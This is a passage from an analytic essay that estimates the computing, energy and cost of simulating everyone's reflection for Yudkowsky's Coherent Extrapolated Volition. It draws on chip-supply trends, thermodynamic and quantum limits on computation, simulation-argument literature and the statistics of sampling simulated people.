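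Starting early would save little time. If the whole stock of chips ran the reference case from now on and every new chip joined it, the run would finish in the second half of 2031, with most of the computing done in the last two years. A project that started in September 2031 would finish less than a year later.

### Electricity

An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts and performs about 1e15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. At the reference figure, each simulated brain therefore needs one chip and about 0.7 kilowatts, 35 times what a real brain uses. Running one simulated brain for a year would take about 6,200 kilowatt-hours, and running 8.3 billion would take about 51,000 terawatt-hours (TWh).

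The world generates roughly 31,000 TWh of electricity a year, so the chips alone would use about 20 months of the world's output. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that all the world's data centres used about 415 TWh in 2024, and projected about 945 TWh for 2030. The reference case would take 123 times the 2024 estimate and 54 times the 2030 projection.

Newer chips do better. The table uses Epoch AI's power ratings, speeds and prices for each chip, with 16-bit numbers throughout.

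| Chip | Power (watts) | Speed (H100 = 1) | Power per brain (kW) | Electricity for the reference case (TWh) | Chips to finish in one year | Price of those chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 700 | 1 | 0.71 | 51,000 | 8.4 billion | $210 trillion |
| Nvidia B200 | 1,200 | 2.53 | 0.48 | 35,000 | 3.3 billion | $120 trillion |
| Nvidia B300 | 1,400 | 2.53 | 0.56 | 41,000 | 3.3 billion | $140 trillion |
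| Google TPU v7 | 960 | 2.33 | 0.42 | 30,000 | 3.6 billion | $42 trillion |

Even on the TPU v7, the most efficient of these chips, the reference case would use about as much electricity as the world uses in a year. Two newer chips, Nvidia's Rubin and Google's TPU 8i, began shipping in 2026. If either needs half as much energy per operation as the TPU v7, the total would fall to about 15,000 TWh, still 36 times what data centres used in 2024.

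All these figures cover only the chips. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, because servers, networking and cooling also use power. That brings the TPU v7 figure to about 60,000 TWh. Using 8-bit numbers would halve it.

The TPU v7 chips alone would use 1.5 million TWh to simulate fifty subjective years, or about 49 years of world electricity generation. At 1e19 FLOP/s per brain, even one subjective year would take nearly 10,000 years of generation. Far more efficient computers are physically possible, but nobody has built them.

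### Money

The chips in the table would last longer than the one-year run, so a fair price for the reference case includes only part of their cost. Suppose an H100 costs $25,000 and works at full speed for five years. It then performs about 1.6e23 operations on 16-bit numbers, at $1.6e-19 per operation. At that rate, the 2.6e32 operations of the reference case cost about $42 trillion.

Epoch AI estimates that a site with about 700,000 H100-equivalents costs $35 billion, or $50,000 for each one. Counting the whole site rather than only the chips therefore doubles the price to $84 trillion. Electricity would add about $7 trillion, at seven cents per kilowatt-hour for 102,000 TWh (the H100 figure doubled for the rest of the site). The earlier estimate of $150 trillion, from renting chips at $2 an hour, is higher partly because a rental price includes the owner's profit and the hours when nobody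 rents the chip.

The TPU v7 brings the chip cost down to about $8 trillion over five years. That is the price Google pays its suppliers, and an outside customer would pay more. Either way, simulating one year of reflection for everyone would cost between a twelfth of the world's annual output and somewhat more than all of it, and the buyer would have to pay for several years' worth of hardware up front. Simulating only a sample of people would reduce the cost in proportion.

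Such a purchase would also push prices up. Hourly rents for AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026 because demand was growing faster than supply, and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* argues that a shortage is likely soon if demand keeps growing as it has.

### What could slow the growth

If computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year, companies would be spending $27 trillion a year on AI chips and data centres by 2031, about a quarter of today's world economy. Epoch AI expects this spending to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. It also says chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so companies would have to spend about 1.9 times as much every year to buy 2.5 times as much computing.

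The companies are already close to the limit of what they can pay for out of their own income. Epoch AI reported in June that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. They can borrow, but lenders will want evidence that the earlier chips have earned back their cost.

Spending forecasts imply that computing power will grow more slowly. The market research firm IDC forecasts that investment in AI infrastructure will pass $1 trillion a year by 2029, up from $318 billion in 2025, according to *Weekly*, a newsletter on the chip industry. IDC evidently counts less than Epoch AI does, but its forecast implies growth of about 33% a year. If chips also become 30% more cost-effective each year, the computing bought would grow about 1.7-fold a year, and by 2034 or 2035 the stock could finish the reference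 case in one year. If spending stopped growing after 2026, better chips alone would make this possible in about 2040.

Electricity is the next constraint. Epoch AI's list had grown to 96 sites by November 2026, with a total capacity of 19.6 gigawatts. If they still represent about 44% of the world's AI computing, the whole stock needs about 45 gigawatts. The record for computing at a single site has doubled every seven months and the record for power every ten, so computing per watt at the largest sites has risen about 1.4-fold a year. If that continued for five years, computing per watt would rise sixfold. With a stock a hundred times as large, the world's AI data centres would then need about 750 gigawatts in 2031. Running at full power for a year, they would use about 6,600 TWh, a fifth of present world generation and seven times the International Energy Agency's 2030 projection for data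 centres of every kind.

Some of the past gains in efficiency also came from storing numbers in fewer bits. Moving from 16 bits to 8 doubled the speed of the same silicon, but chip designers can't repeat that many times before the numbers become too imprecise. Brain simulations may reach that limit sooner than language models, because their errors build up over much longer runs.

Memory limits this job more than computing speed does. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, and newer AI chips have about as much for each unit of computing speed, so the world's 2026 stock of AI chips holds about 3.4e18 bytes. At 2 petabytes per brain, that is enough for only about 1,700 people at once, although the chips are fast enough to run 83 million at 1e15 FLOP/s per brain. Swapping people in and out of cheaper, slower memory would leave the chips idle much of the time.

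Holding models of all 8.3 billion people in fast memory would take about five million times as much of it as exists today. If fast memory grows as quickly as computing power, doubling every nine months, there will be enough in 2043, twelve years after there is enough computing power. It might grow more slowly. An earlier edition of Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identified high-bandwidth memory, along with the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor, as a main bottleneck in making AI chips in 2025.

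Finally, whoever ran the extrapolation would have to control the hardware. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together used less than half. OpenAI's share was about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, which would take nearly 2,500 years to run the reference case. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. If it kept quadrupling every year, by August 2031 OpenAI would have enough to run the reference case in a year, but that would require about as many chips as the trend predicts for the entire world. Its growth would have to slow before then unless it also made the whole industry grow faster.

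### The case for faster growth

Epoch AI found some signs that growth had slowed further since 2024, but they were not statistically significant, and the slowdown may only reflect the gap between two generations of chips. Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of Rubin, the newer generation, in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

Shipments of Google's TPUs through Broadcom, which helps design and make them, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. Broadcom's revenue from AI chips rose 221% from a year earlier, and its chief executive, Hock Tan, said the business might double again in 2027, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* (2026). CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom has arranged with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to support more than 20 gigawatts of computing for OpenAI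 and Anthropic by the end of 2028. That is nearly half the estimated power capacity of today's whole stock. Broadcom has an interest in sounding optimistic, but the first $35 billion of financing closed in June.

Individual sites are also growing faster than the stock. The record for computing power at a single site has risen 3.3-fold a year since August 2024. Epoch AI expects the record to return to that trend, after a pause, around the start of 2028, when Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents. If the trend continues, by about 2033 one site could finish the reference case in a year. The data points are few and noisy, and Epoch AI varies them to get a range of growth rates, which would put the date anywhere from 2031 to 2036.

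Peak speed may understate progress on work that, like brain simulation, depends heavily on moving data in and out of memory. One example is agentic inference, in which language models carry out long tasks. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. If capacity for brain simulation grew as fast as capacity for agentic inference, it would increase a hundredfold in about three years. But engineers have spent years tuning chips and software for language models, and very few people are doing the same for spiking neurons.

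The spending limit might not hold either. Epoch AI thinks that once leading developers run out of other people's chips to take over, they could keep quadrupling their computing only if AI dramatically accelerated the economy. An AI capable of carrying out CEV might well cause such an acceleration by designing better chips and helping to build the factories and power stations. In that case, more computing would be available for the extrapolation than the trends of 2022 to 2026 imply, and the dates in the table would be too late.

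## What the laws of physics allow

An Nvidia H100 chip uses about 7e-13 joules for each 16-bit FLOP, and at that rate the reference case takes more electricity than the world generates in a year. Future chips will use less energy per FLOP. Physics sets a minimum on the energy used by any computer that erases data as it works, which all ordinary computers do. It also limits how many operations per second a computer can perform with a given amount of energy.

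### The least heat per erased bit

A memory cell that stores one bit can be in either of two states. To erase it, the computer sets it to 0 whatever it held before, so two possible states become one. The entropy of a system is k ln W, where W is the number of states it might be in and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38e-23 joules per kelvin. Erasing the cell lowers its entropy from k ln 2 to k ln 1, which is zero. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. Surroundings at temperature T gain that much by absorbing kT ln 2 of heat. At 300 kelvin, a warm room, this comes to

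1.38e-23 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9e-21 joules per bit

This is the Landauer limit, named after Rolf Landauer of IBM, who published it in 1961. Centauri Dreams' *A Black Cloud of Computation* (2021) gives the inverse, a maximum of 3.5e13 bit operations per erg (a ten-millionth of a joule).

If each FLOP erased one bit, the reference case would give off 2.6e32 × 2.9e-21 joules, or about 7.5e11 joules. That is roughly 210,000 kilowatt-hours, which a large power station generates in 12 minutes. H100s would use 250 million times as much energy for the same work.

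The limit is proportional to temperature, so a colder computer can erase more bits per joule. But the power a surface radiates is proportional to the fourth power of its temperature. At the limit, a computer in space running at 30 kelvin would use a tenth as much energy per bit as one at 300 kelvin, though it would need a thousand times the radiating surface to erase bits at the same rate.

### Why a FLOP erases more than one bit

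An AND gate takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. If the output is 0, the inputs could have been 00, 01 or 10, so the gate has lost information. It also overwrites the previous value on its output wire. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers and adding the product to a third takes very roughly a thousand gates, so an ordinary chip erases something like a thousand bits per FLOP.

If each FLOP erased a thousand bits, the reference case would need about 0.2 terawatt-hours (TWh). H100s would still use 250,000 times as much. Most of that excess comes from how chips represent and move bits. A chip stores each bit as a charge of many electrons so that heat rarely flips it, and it discards that charge each time the bit switches. It also uses energy to send data along wires and fetch it from memory.

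A circuit could also erase fewer than a thousand bits. Replacing two 16-bit numbers with their sum destroys about 16 bits, and the other erasures come from discarding intermediate results that a different circuit could clean up reversibly.

### Computing without erasing

In the 1950s John von Neumann guessed, wrongly, that every logical operation must give off kT ln 2 of heat, as Lloyd recounts in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000). Landauer showed that only operations that merge several possible inputs into one output have to give off heat. A NOT gate merges nothing, because its input can always be worked out from its output, so it needn't give off any. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any computation using only reversible steps like this.

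One building block of reversible computing is the Toffoli gate, which has three inputs and three outputs. It passes the first two bits through unchanged and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, and no information is lost because those two are still there. But a reversible program accumulates leftover bits. Bennett's solution is to run the program forwards, copy out the answer, and then run the program backwards to return the leftovers to their starting values. This roughly doubles the number of operations, and the memory has to hold every leftover until the backward run reaches it.

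A simulated brain constantly loses information as leaky neurons lose their charge and synapses change strength, so a reversible simulation of a year of reflection would build up a huge record of what was lost. The program could clear this record in stages by repeating more of the computation. Only the wishes at the end need to be kept, and those take up very little space.

Even a reversible computer produces heat when it makes errors, because it has to detect faulty bits and push them out into its surroundings. Lloyd counts this as one erasure per error. Suppose a reversible computer ran the reference case forwards and backwards, using a thousand gate operations per FLOP and making one error in a million operations. It would give off about 1.5e9 joules, or 415 kilowatt-hours, about what a household uses in a month. Lloyd notes that engineers have built reversible electronic circuits that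 waste considerably less energy than conventional ones. No one has built a large processor that comes close to these figures.

### How fast a joule can compute

The energy inside a computer limits its speed, however little heat it gives off. A bit flips when the system that holds it moves to a state completely distinguishable from the one it was in, and quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for that. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin derived this minimum in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, and *Spacetime foam* (2008) gives their proof in a few lines.

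A quantum system is a mixture of states of definite energy, each oscillating at a rate proportional to its energy. Let S be the overlap between the system now and the system at the start. S begins at 1, and the system has become fully distinguishable when S reaches 0. If the system has energy E_n with probability p_n, counting up from its lowest possible energy, the real part of S after time t is the sum of p_n cos(E_n t/ħ), where ħ is Planck's constant h divided by 2π. For every x from zero upwards,

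cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x)

If we apply this to each term and add the results, the x parts combine into the average energy E multiplied by t/ħ. The sine parts combine into the imaginary part of S, which is zero when S is zero. That leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, so t can't be less than h/4E. A computer with energy E can therefore perform at most 4E/h operations per second, or about 6e33 per second for each joule.

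Lloyd applied the formula to all the energy in one kilogram of matter (E = mc², or 9e16 joules) and got 5.4e50 operations per second. Dividing the energy among more processors doesn't change the total, because each one runs proportionally slower. To use all that energy, the kilogram would have to become radiation at about 6e8 kelvin, and Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if it made fewer than one error in 1e10 operations, removing the errors would take 4e26 watts, slightly more than the Sun's total output of 3.8e26 watts.

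He also considered matter in its usual state, in which a kilogram holds about 1e25 atomic nuclei. If each nucleus stored a bit and the natural forces between nuclei and electrons performed the logic, a kilogram could perform about 1e40 operations per second. At 2 petabytes per brain, working copies of all 8.3 billion people take 1.3e26 bits, which would fit in 13 kilograms. At a thousand gate operations per FLOP, those 13 kilograms could run the reference case in about two microseconds, but only if the logic were almost perfectly reversible. If each operation erased a bit at room temperature, one kilogram would have to give off 2.9e19 watts of heat, about 170 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

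Real devices fall short of the quantum limit for other reasons. *Quantum speed limits* (2017), a review, cites work by Jordan showing that energy alone doesn't determine how fast a computer can run. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) identifies every system that can reach the limit. A system can't reach it if there is some chance, however small, of finding the system in each of its possible states, as is true of anything above absolute zero.

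### Everyone who has ever lived

The best-known estimate of what it would take to simulate a very large number of minds comes from Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, a philosophy paper arguing that one of three things must be true. Almost no civilisation like ours survives to reach technological maturity, or almost none that does is interested in simulating its ancestors, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation ourselves. The argument needs simulated ancestors to be affordable, so Bostrom estimated the computing required for the entire mental history of humankind:

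100 billion people × 50 years each × 30 million seconds per year × 1e14 to 1e17 operations per second per brain

Bostrom's calculation is the formula for CEV's computing needs with the overheads set to 1, because he expects simulating the surroundings to add almost no computation. He gives the result as 1e33 to 1e36 operations, but his inputs multiply to 1.5e34 to 1.5e37, about 15 times more. He says his argument would survive an error of several orders of magnitude.

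Human history totals 5 trillion person-years. If everyone now alive reflected for 600 years, they would match that total. At 1e15 FLOP/s per brain, modeling either would take about 1.6e35 FLOP.

Bostrom's lower estimates of the computing power needed to simulate a brain are easier to justify for his purpose than for Yudkowsky's, because Bostrom's simulated people only have to be people who might have lived, whereas CEV has to model particular individuals.

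### Computers the size of planets and solar systems

To show that such a total is achievable, Bostrom used a rough estimate of 1e42 operations per second for a computer with the mass of a large planet. The estimate comes from *Matrioshka Brains* (1999), a manuscript by the futurist Robert Bradbury. Bostrom describes the design as using only mechanisms that are already understood. He calculated that such a computer could simulate all of human history in one second with less than a millionth of its capacity, but the corrected product raises this to as much as 15 millionths.

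Getting rid of the heat is harder. At 300 kelvin, each square metre of surface radiates about 460 watts, so a planet the size of Jupiter can lose 2.9e19 watts, which lets it erase 1e40 bits per second. To perform 1e42 operations per second, it could erase only one bit per hundred operations. If it erased a bit with every operation, its surface would heat up to about 1,400 kelvin. Bradbury had given up on planet-sized computers by July 1999. In *M-Brains trump J-Brains* (1999), a message to an online discussion group, he called them obsolete because something the size of Jupiter couldn't use a star's full power without melting, and would waste most of its energy pumping coolant around.

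His alternative was the Matrioshka brain, named after Russian nesting dolls. Swarms of solar-powered computers would surround a star in nested shells. The innermost shell would run on starlight and radiate its waste heat outwards, the next shell would run on that heat, and so on. In another message defending the design, *Reversible computing & MBrains*, Bradbury explains that each shell has to be cooler than the one inside it and needs more radiator material.

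A single shell around the Sun that radiates outwards at 300 kelvin would have to be 1.7 times as far out as the Earth, beyond the orbit of Mars. If all 3.8e26 watts of the Sun's output went into erasing bits at that temperature, the computers could erase 1.3e47 bits per second. Computers at 30 kelvin could erase ten times as many, but the shell would have to be a hundred times wider, several times as far out as Pluto.

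Estimates of such a structure's computing power depend almost entirely on the assumed hardware. Four physics students at the University of Leicester calculated in *Matrioshka Brain* (Eddison, Marsden et al., 2017) that it would be 9e18 times as powerful as the leading supercomputer of the day, or 1.1e36 FLOP/s. That is about a hundred billion times below the Landauer figure, mainly because it implies roughly the efficiency of 2017 supercomputers. At that speed, the structure would still finish the reference case in a quarter of a millisecond.

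### Reflection against the limits

The table compares the computing needed to model everyone's reflection with a planet's computing capacity and the Sun's energy output. The planet column uses Bradbury's 1e42 operations per second and counts each FLOP as one operation. The Sun column shows how long the Sun takes to give off the energy needed if each FLOP erases one bit at 300 kelvin. The brain figures are, in order, the reference value, the 2025 estimate, the 2008 estimate for electrophysiology and the 2008 estimate for single molecules.

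| FLOP/s per brain | Subjective time each | Total FLOP | Planet-sized computer | Sun's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e15 | 1 year | 2.6e32 | 2.6e-10 seconds | 2e-15 seconds |
| 1e15 | 50 years | 1.3e34 | 1.3e-8 seconds | 1e-13 seconds |
| 1e15 | 1 million years | 2.6e38 | 0.26 milliseconds | 2e-9 seconds |
| 1e19 | 1 year | 2.6e36 | 2.6e-6 seconds | 2e-11 seconds |
| 1e19 | 50 years | 1.3e38 | 0.13 milliseconds | 1e-9 seconds |
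| 1e19 | 1 million years | 2.6e42 | 2.6 seconds | 2e-5 seconds |
| 1e22 | 1 year | 2.6e39 | 2.6 milliseconds | 2e-8 seconds |
| 1e22 | 50 years | 1.3e41 | 0.13 seconds | 1e-6 seconds |
| 1e22 | 1 million years | 2.6e45 | 43 minutes | 0.02 seconds |
| 1e43 | 1 year | 2.6e60 | 83 billion years | 620,000 years |
| 1e43 | 50 years | 1.3e62 | 4 trillion years | 31 million years |
| 1e43 | 1 million years | 2.6e66 | 8e16 years | 620 billion years |

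Apart from the molecular rows, these results leave a lot of room for error. If each FLOP erased a thousand bits, the longest time in the Sun column for the rows above them would rise from 0.02 seconds to 20 seconds. Fifty years of reflection at 1e22 FLOP/s per brain, with 300 histories and a 10% allowance for the environment, takes 4.3e43 FLOP. The Sun emits enough energy for that in 0.3 seconds at a thousand bits per FLOP, or in about 22 hours at the efficiency of an H100.

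These times are based only on computing capacity. The simulation would take longer because each person's thoughts have to happen in order. At a millionfold speed-up, the million years of reflection would take one calendar year. At 1e15 FLOP/s per brain and one erased bit per FLOP, each mind would then use about 3 watts, and everyone together about 24 gigawatts. Over the year, that would come to roughly 210 TWh, half of the electricity the world's data centres used in 2024.

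The simulations in the molecular rows would take too much energy. Simulating one subjective year for everyone, at one erased bit per FLOP, would use 620,000 years of sunlight. The level just above the molecular one in the 2008 list, which tracks where protein complexes are in the cell, would use two seconds of sunlight. The difference is mostly due to the very short time steps needed to simulate moving molecules. The quantum speed limit would permit the molecular simulation. At Lloyd's rate for ordinary matter, a computer with the mass of the Earth could do the required 2.6e60 operations in about 40 microseconds if it erased almost nothing. So if minds did depend on every molecule, the literal version of CEV would need reversible computers or a way to simulate the chemistry with less computation.

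### Vazza's bound

Franco Vazza, an astrophysicist at the University of Bologna, argues in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (2025) that nobody in a universe like ours could simulate even the Earth. This looks like the opposite of Bostrom's conclusion. Vazza starts with the most information that a region of a given size and mass can hold, a bound from black hole physics. He multiplies it by the Landauer limit at 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of empty space, to find the least energy needed to write that information once.

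| What the computer simulates | Finest detail (cm) | Bits | Energy (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible universe | 1.6e-33 | 3.5e124 | 8.9e101 |
| Earth, full detail | 1.6e-33 | 9.8e74 | About 3e52 |
| Earth, reduced detail | 1.2e-21 | 1.65e51 | 4.3e28 |

The visible universe contains about 2.7e71 joules, which is not enough energy to simulate another universe like it. Simulating the Earth in full detail would take the energy in the mass of a globular cluster, a ball of hundreds of thousands of stars, and about as much again for each time step.

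The reduced version must be detailed enough to reproduce observations of high-energy neutrinos, which cross the whole planet before detectors pick them up. That requires a resolution of 1.2e-21 centimetres or finer. Writing down a simulation this detailed takes only as much energy as the Sun gives off in two minutes. Running it is harder, because following such a neutrino takes time steps of 4e-32 seconds, or more than 1e31 updates of every bit per simulated second. Vazza calculates that even a black hole, which performs the most operations per bit that physics allows, would take between 14 million and 100 million years to simulate one second.

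These figures are for simulating matter. Working copies of everyone's brain take about 1e25 times fewer bits than the reduced Earth. Writing those bits once at room temperature takes at least 0.1 kilowatt-hours, by Landauer's limit, which is enough to run a kettle for three minutes. The brain simulation's time steps are about a tenth of a millisecond. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019) similarly gives more than 1e80 FLOP/s for simulating every atom in the observable universe in real time and 1e15 to 1e20 FLOP/s for one human mind.

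Bostrom called simulating the universe at the quantum level "obviously infeasible" in 2003. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) says that critiques like Vazza's miss the point because a simulator can leave out whatever nobody is looking at and fill in details when somebody checks. Edge and Brown (2026) published a commentary on Vazza's paper in the same journal. The accompanying blog post, *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, argues that experience is what needs to be simulated. It cites research finding that people take in and act on only about 10 bits per second. That figure measures the rate at which people process information, not how much computing their thinking takes, so it is a poor reason to expect a mind to need less computing than the estimates above.

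Vazza did consider simulating only brains. He accepts that physics doesn't obviously rule out simulating a single mind that hallucinates everything else. But he thinks that many minds sharing a consistent world would soon require a detailed model of the planet, at least once they started doing experiments. Vazza (2026) responded to the commentary in a Mastodon post, saying he stood by his view.

An extrapolation doesn't have to fool the people inside it and can give them real experimental results, so Vazza's bound would matter in only a few situations. If the extrapolation had to use the underlying physics to calculate the results of experiments nobody had done, the environment could need any amount of computing. The same would be true if "knew more" meant that people should learn everything in a finished physics, and the AI had to generate that knowledge by simulation.

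There is no evidence that thought depends on detail at the smallest scales, and Vazza remarks that his reduced scale seems safely smaller than any process known to matter in biology. If thought did depend on such detail, the bound would also apply directly to brains. A 1.4-kilogram brain with a radius of 7 centimetres can hold at most 2.5e42 bits. Recording everyone's brain once in that much detail would take as much energy as the Sun emits in 24 minutes, even at 2.7 kelvin, and a single second of thought would need an enormous number of updates.

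### What physics permits and what people can build

Lloyd warns that there is no guarantee anyone will reach the limits he describes. He notes that small quantum computers already flip individual bits at the quantum speed limit, using one nuclear spin per bit, but they compute slowly because almost all their energy is locked up in the mass of their atoms. He wrote in 2000 that two more decades of progress at the usual rate would bring computers to the scale of single atoms, but in 2026 a transistor still contains many thousands of atoms.

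Atomic-scale memory would also need enormous numbers of connections working at once, because reading or writing 1e23 bits through one connection that carries 1e12 bits per second would take thousands of years. Drexler's 1992 design for a computer, which Bostrom cites, would perform 1e21 instructions per second and be the size of a sugar cube, not counting its cooling and power supply. About 8,300 such computers could finish the reference case in a year, but nobody has made one.

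Google's TPU v7 uses about 4.2e-13 joules per 16-bit FLOP, about 150,000 times the Landauer limit for a FLOP that erases a thousand bits. Closing the gap would take 35 years even if computing per watt kept rising about 1.4-fold a year.

The hypothetical 1e30 FLOP/s computer that gives the reference case a running time of four minutes would draw 4.2e17 watts if it were built from TPU v7 chips, more than twice the sunlight that reaches the Earth. At the Landauer limit, with a thousand bits erased per FLOP, it would draw 2.9e12 watts, a little less than the world's current electricity generation. According to Centauri Dreams, the astrophysicists Greg Laughlin, Fred Adams and their colleagues calculated that if computing's demand for power keeps growing as it has, in about a century it would exceed the energy the whole planet receives.

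Past that point, the computers would have to leave the Earth. A shell around the Sun at 300 kelvin has an area of 8e23 square metres, and at one kilogram per square metre it would have more mass than Mars. Eddison and colleagues concluded that a Matrioshka brain would take more resources than are available. Modelling everyone at full fidelity needs only a tiny part of such a structure, unless the model has to follow single molecules. At 1e22 FLOP/s per brain and the efficiency of an H100, simulating one subjective year for everyone takes 1.8e27 joules. That is about five seconds of the Sun's output, but more than 300 years of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

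## Extrapolating a sample instead of everyone

Simulating everyone takes so much computing mostly because there are 8.3 billion people. Pollsters estimate the views of large populations by questioning a few thousand people. If simulating a random sample of that size were enough, the computing needed would fall by a factor of about three million.

### A standard of 78% to 82%

In the fifth of his Previously Asked Questions, Yudkowsky answered a common question about what the AI should do if it can't model people accurately without simulating them in such detail that the simulations become people. He said he could imagine other people, and roughly predict them, without creating new people in his head. Perfect simulation is impossible anyway, because random quantum events would make the copy and the original diverge. Even if everyone already lived as software on sealed hardware, nobody could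 get a perfect extrapolation before running the process itself. He therefore asked only for general features of the outcome that an AI could predict with confidence.

One such feature is the share of people who would agree with a proposition, since a population may be easier to predict than any one of its members. Insurers similarly forecast how many customers will die this year without knowing which ones. Yudkowsky thought that 99% confidence that between 78% and 82% of people would agree might be enough for "emergency first aid" and for writing the first program's replacement. He expected people to be more likely to agree where the need was more obvious. But he admitted that if people's extrapolated wishes varied too much, nobody could say what humanity wanted even in an emergency, and CEV would fail.

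### A sample of 2,650

Suppose the AI picks people at random, simulates each one separately and counts how many end up agreeing. The arithmetic is the same as for repeated runs of a whole society, but each draw is one person. If the true share is 80%, the share in a sample of 2,650 people has a 99% chance of being within two percentage points of it. The calculation doesn't depend on the size of the population, so a city of a million would need practically the same sample as the whole world.

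One subjective year for 2,650 people takes 2,650 × 3.15e22, or about 8.3e25 FLOP. That is a sixth of the computation used to train Grok 4. The table shows the computation needed for the same sample at other lengths and levels of detail. The last column assumes that all the world's AI chips in 2026 work at peak speed.

| FLOP/s per brain | Subjective time each | FLOP for 2,650 people | Compared with training Grok 4 | Time on the world's AI chips |
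|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e15 | 1 year | 8.3e25 | One sixth | 17 minutes |
| 1e15 | 50 years | 4.2e27 | 8 times | 14 hours |
| 1e19 | 1 year | 8.3e29 | 1,700 times | 4 months |
| 1e19 | 50 years | 4.2e31 | 83,000 times | 16 years |
| 1e22 | 1 year | 8.3e32 | 1.7 million times | 320 years |

All of these figures assume working emulations of particular people, which nobody has. At $1 per neuron, a hundredth of the recent price, mapping 2,650 brains would cost about $230 trillion, or roughly two years of world output. The mapping would also kill the people in the sample unless the AI waited until they had died. The software is also far from ready. At the speed of the Fudan simulation, simulating one subjective year for the sample would take 65 years on 2,650 clusters with a total of 37 million GPUs.

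The sample size of 2,650 also accounts only for chance in who is picked, while Yudkowsky's 99% confidence has to cover everything that could make the prediction wrong. If the emulations left out some brain chemistry and so made people three points more agreeable than they really are, simulating all 8.3 billion would still give an answer three points too high.

### Rare views and strong ones

A random sample of 2,650 people can measure large groups well but may miss small ones. If a fraction p of people hold a view, the chance that n random people include none of them is (1 − p)^n. To bring that chance down to 5%, n has to be about 3/p. With this sample, a view shared by nine million people has about a 5% chance of being missed. On average, the sample would include less than one person from any country with fewer than about three million people. If 10,000 people live in uncontacted tribes,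 the chance that the sample includes any of them is about one in 300.

To have a 95% chance of including someone with a view that one person in a million holds, the AI needs to simulate about three million people. Simulating each of them for one subjective year takes 9.4e28 FLOP, which is 190 times the computing used to train Grok 4 but only 1/2,800 of the reference case. For the same chance of including someone with a view that only eight people in the world hold, the AI would have to simulate nearly a third of humanity.

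How much it matters that a sample could miss small groups depends on how CEV treats them. Yudkowsky wanted it to be easier to block an agreement than to create one, and he wanted fewer people to be needed to rule out a more specific future. Under that rule, the few thousand people who foresee a particular disaster might have good reason to be heard, and a small sample would probably miss them. But he gave no threshold, and later in the same paper he reduced these rules to suggestions that the first program might not include.

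A sample of 2,650 people can handle his example of a clear wish held by 10% of people defeating a muddled one held by 60%, because it would include about 265 of the 10%. It is less reliable when a very small group has very strong feelings. Suppose 60% of people mildly favour a plan, and one person in a thousand opposes it a thousand times as strongly. Averaged over everyone, the strength of feeling is 0.6 for and 1.0 against, so the plan should lose. The sample would include 2.65 of the opponents on average, but about a quarter of the time it would include none or only one, and the plan would win.

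Pollsters question a disproportionate number of people from small groups, then give each person's answers less weight. An AI could do the same with languages. Simulating a thousand speakers of each of the world's 7,000 or so languages for a year would take 2.2e29 FLOP in total. This method works only for groups somebody has thought to list, and people with the same rare view may have nothing else in common. The AI could also run a very crude model of everybody, look for people whose predicted wishes seem unusual, and simulate those people in detail. This would find a rare view only if the crude model showed some trace of it.

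### People who influence one another

The arithmetic so far treats each person as an independent draw, but people who grow up together influence one another. Statisticians measure how alike the members of a group become with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if they are no more alike than strangers and 1 if they all agree. When n people live in groups of m, they give as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

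independent people. If the 2,650 all live in one simulated village and ρ is only 0.01, they are worth about 96 independent people. That would widen the margin from two points to more than ten.

Adding more people to the village hardly helps. With ρ at 0.01, a single society of 8.3 billion would be equivalent to 100 independent people, barely more than the village. Simulating separate groups is a better use of the computing. Forty-four groups of 150, or 6,600 people, would be equivalent to 2,650 independent people and would take 2.1e26 FLOP for one subjective year, less than half of what training Grok 4 took. If ρ were 0.1, the AI would need about 280 groups to match that. But groups of 150 have no mass media, national politics or world religions, so they might show how villages mature but little about how humanity would. Yudkowsky wanted the extrapolation to include the social forces that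 make people kinder, and some of those probably need larger societies.

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts used separate worlds in much the same way to study social influence. They let 14,341 people listen to 48 unfamiliar songs and download the ones they liked. Some people chose without knowing what others had done. The rest were each in one of eight worlds and could see how often others in that world had downloaded each song. Popularity varied a lot between worlds, though the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. One song that ranked near the middle among people who chose independently came first in one world and fortieth in another.

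If moral opinion works like this, a sample of separate societies would show which conclusions nearly all of them reach and which depend on accident. The difference matters because Yudkowsky wanted CEV to leave options open where humanity's course is unpredictable and wait for people to decide. If the unpredictability grew too great, he thought a young AI should put the problem aside and call a programmer, or shut itself down in an orderly way.

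### What real assemblies have found

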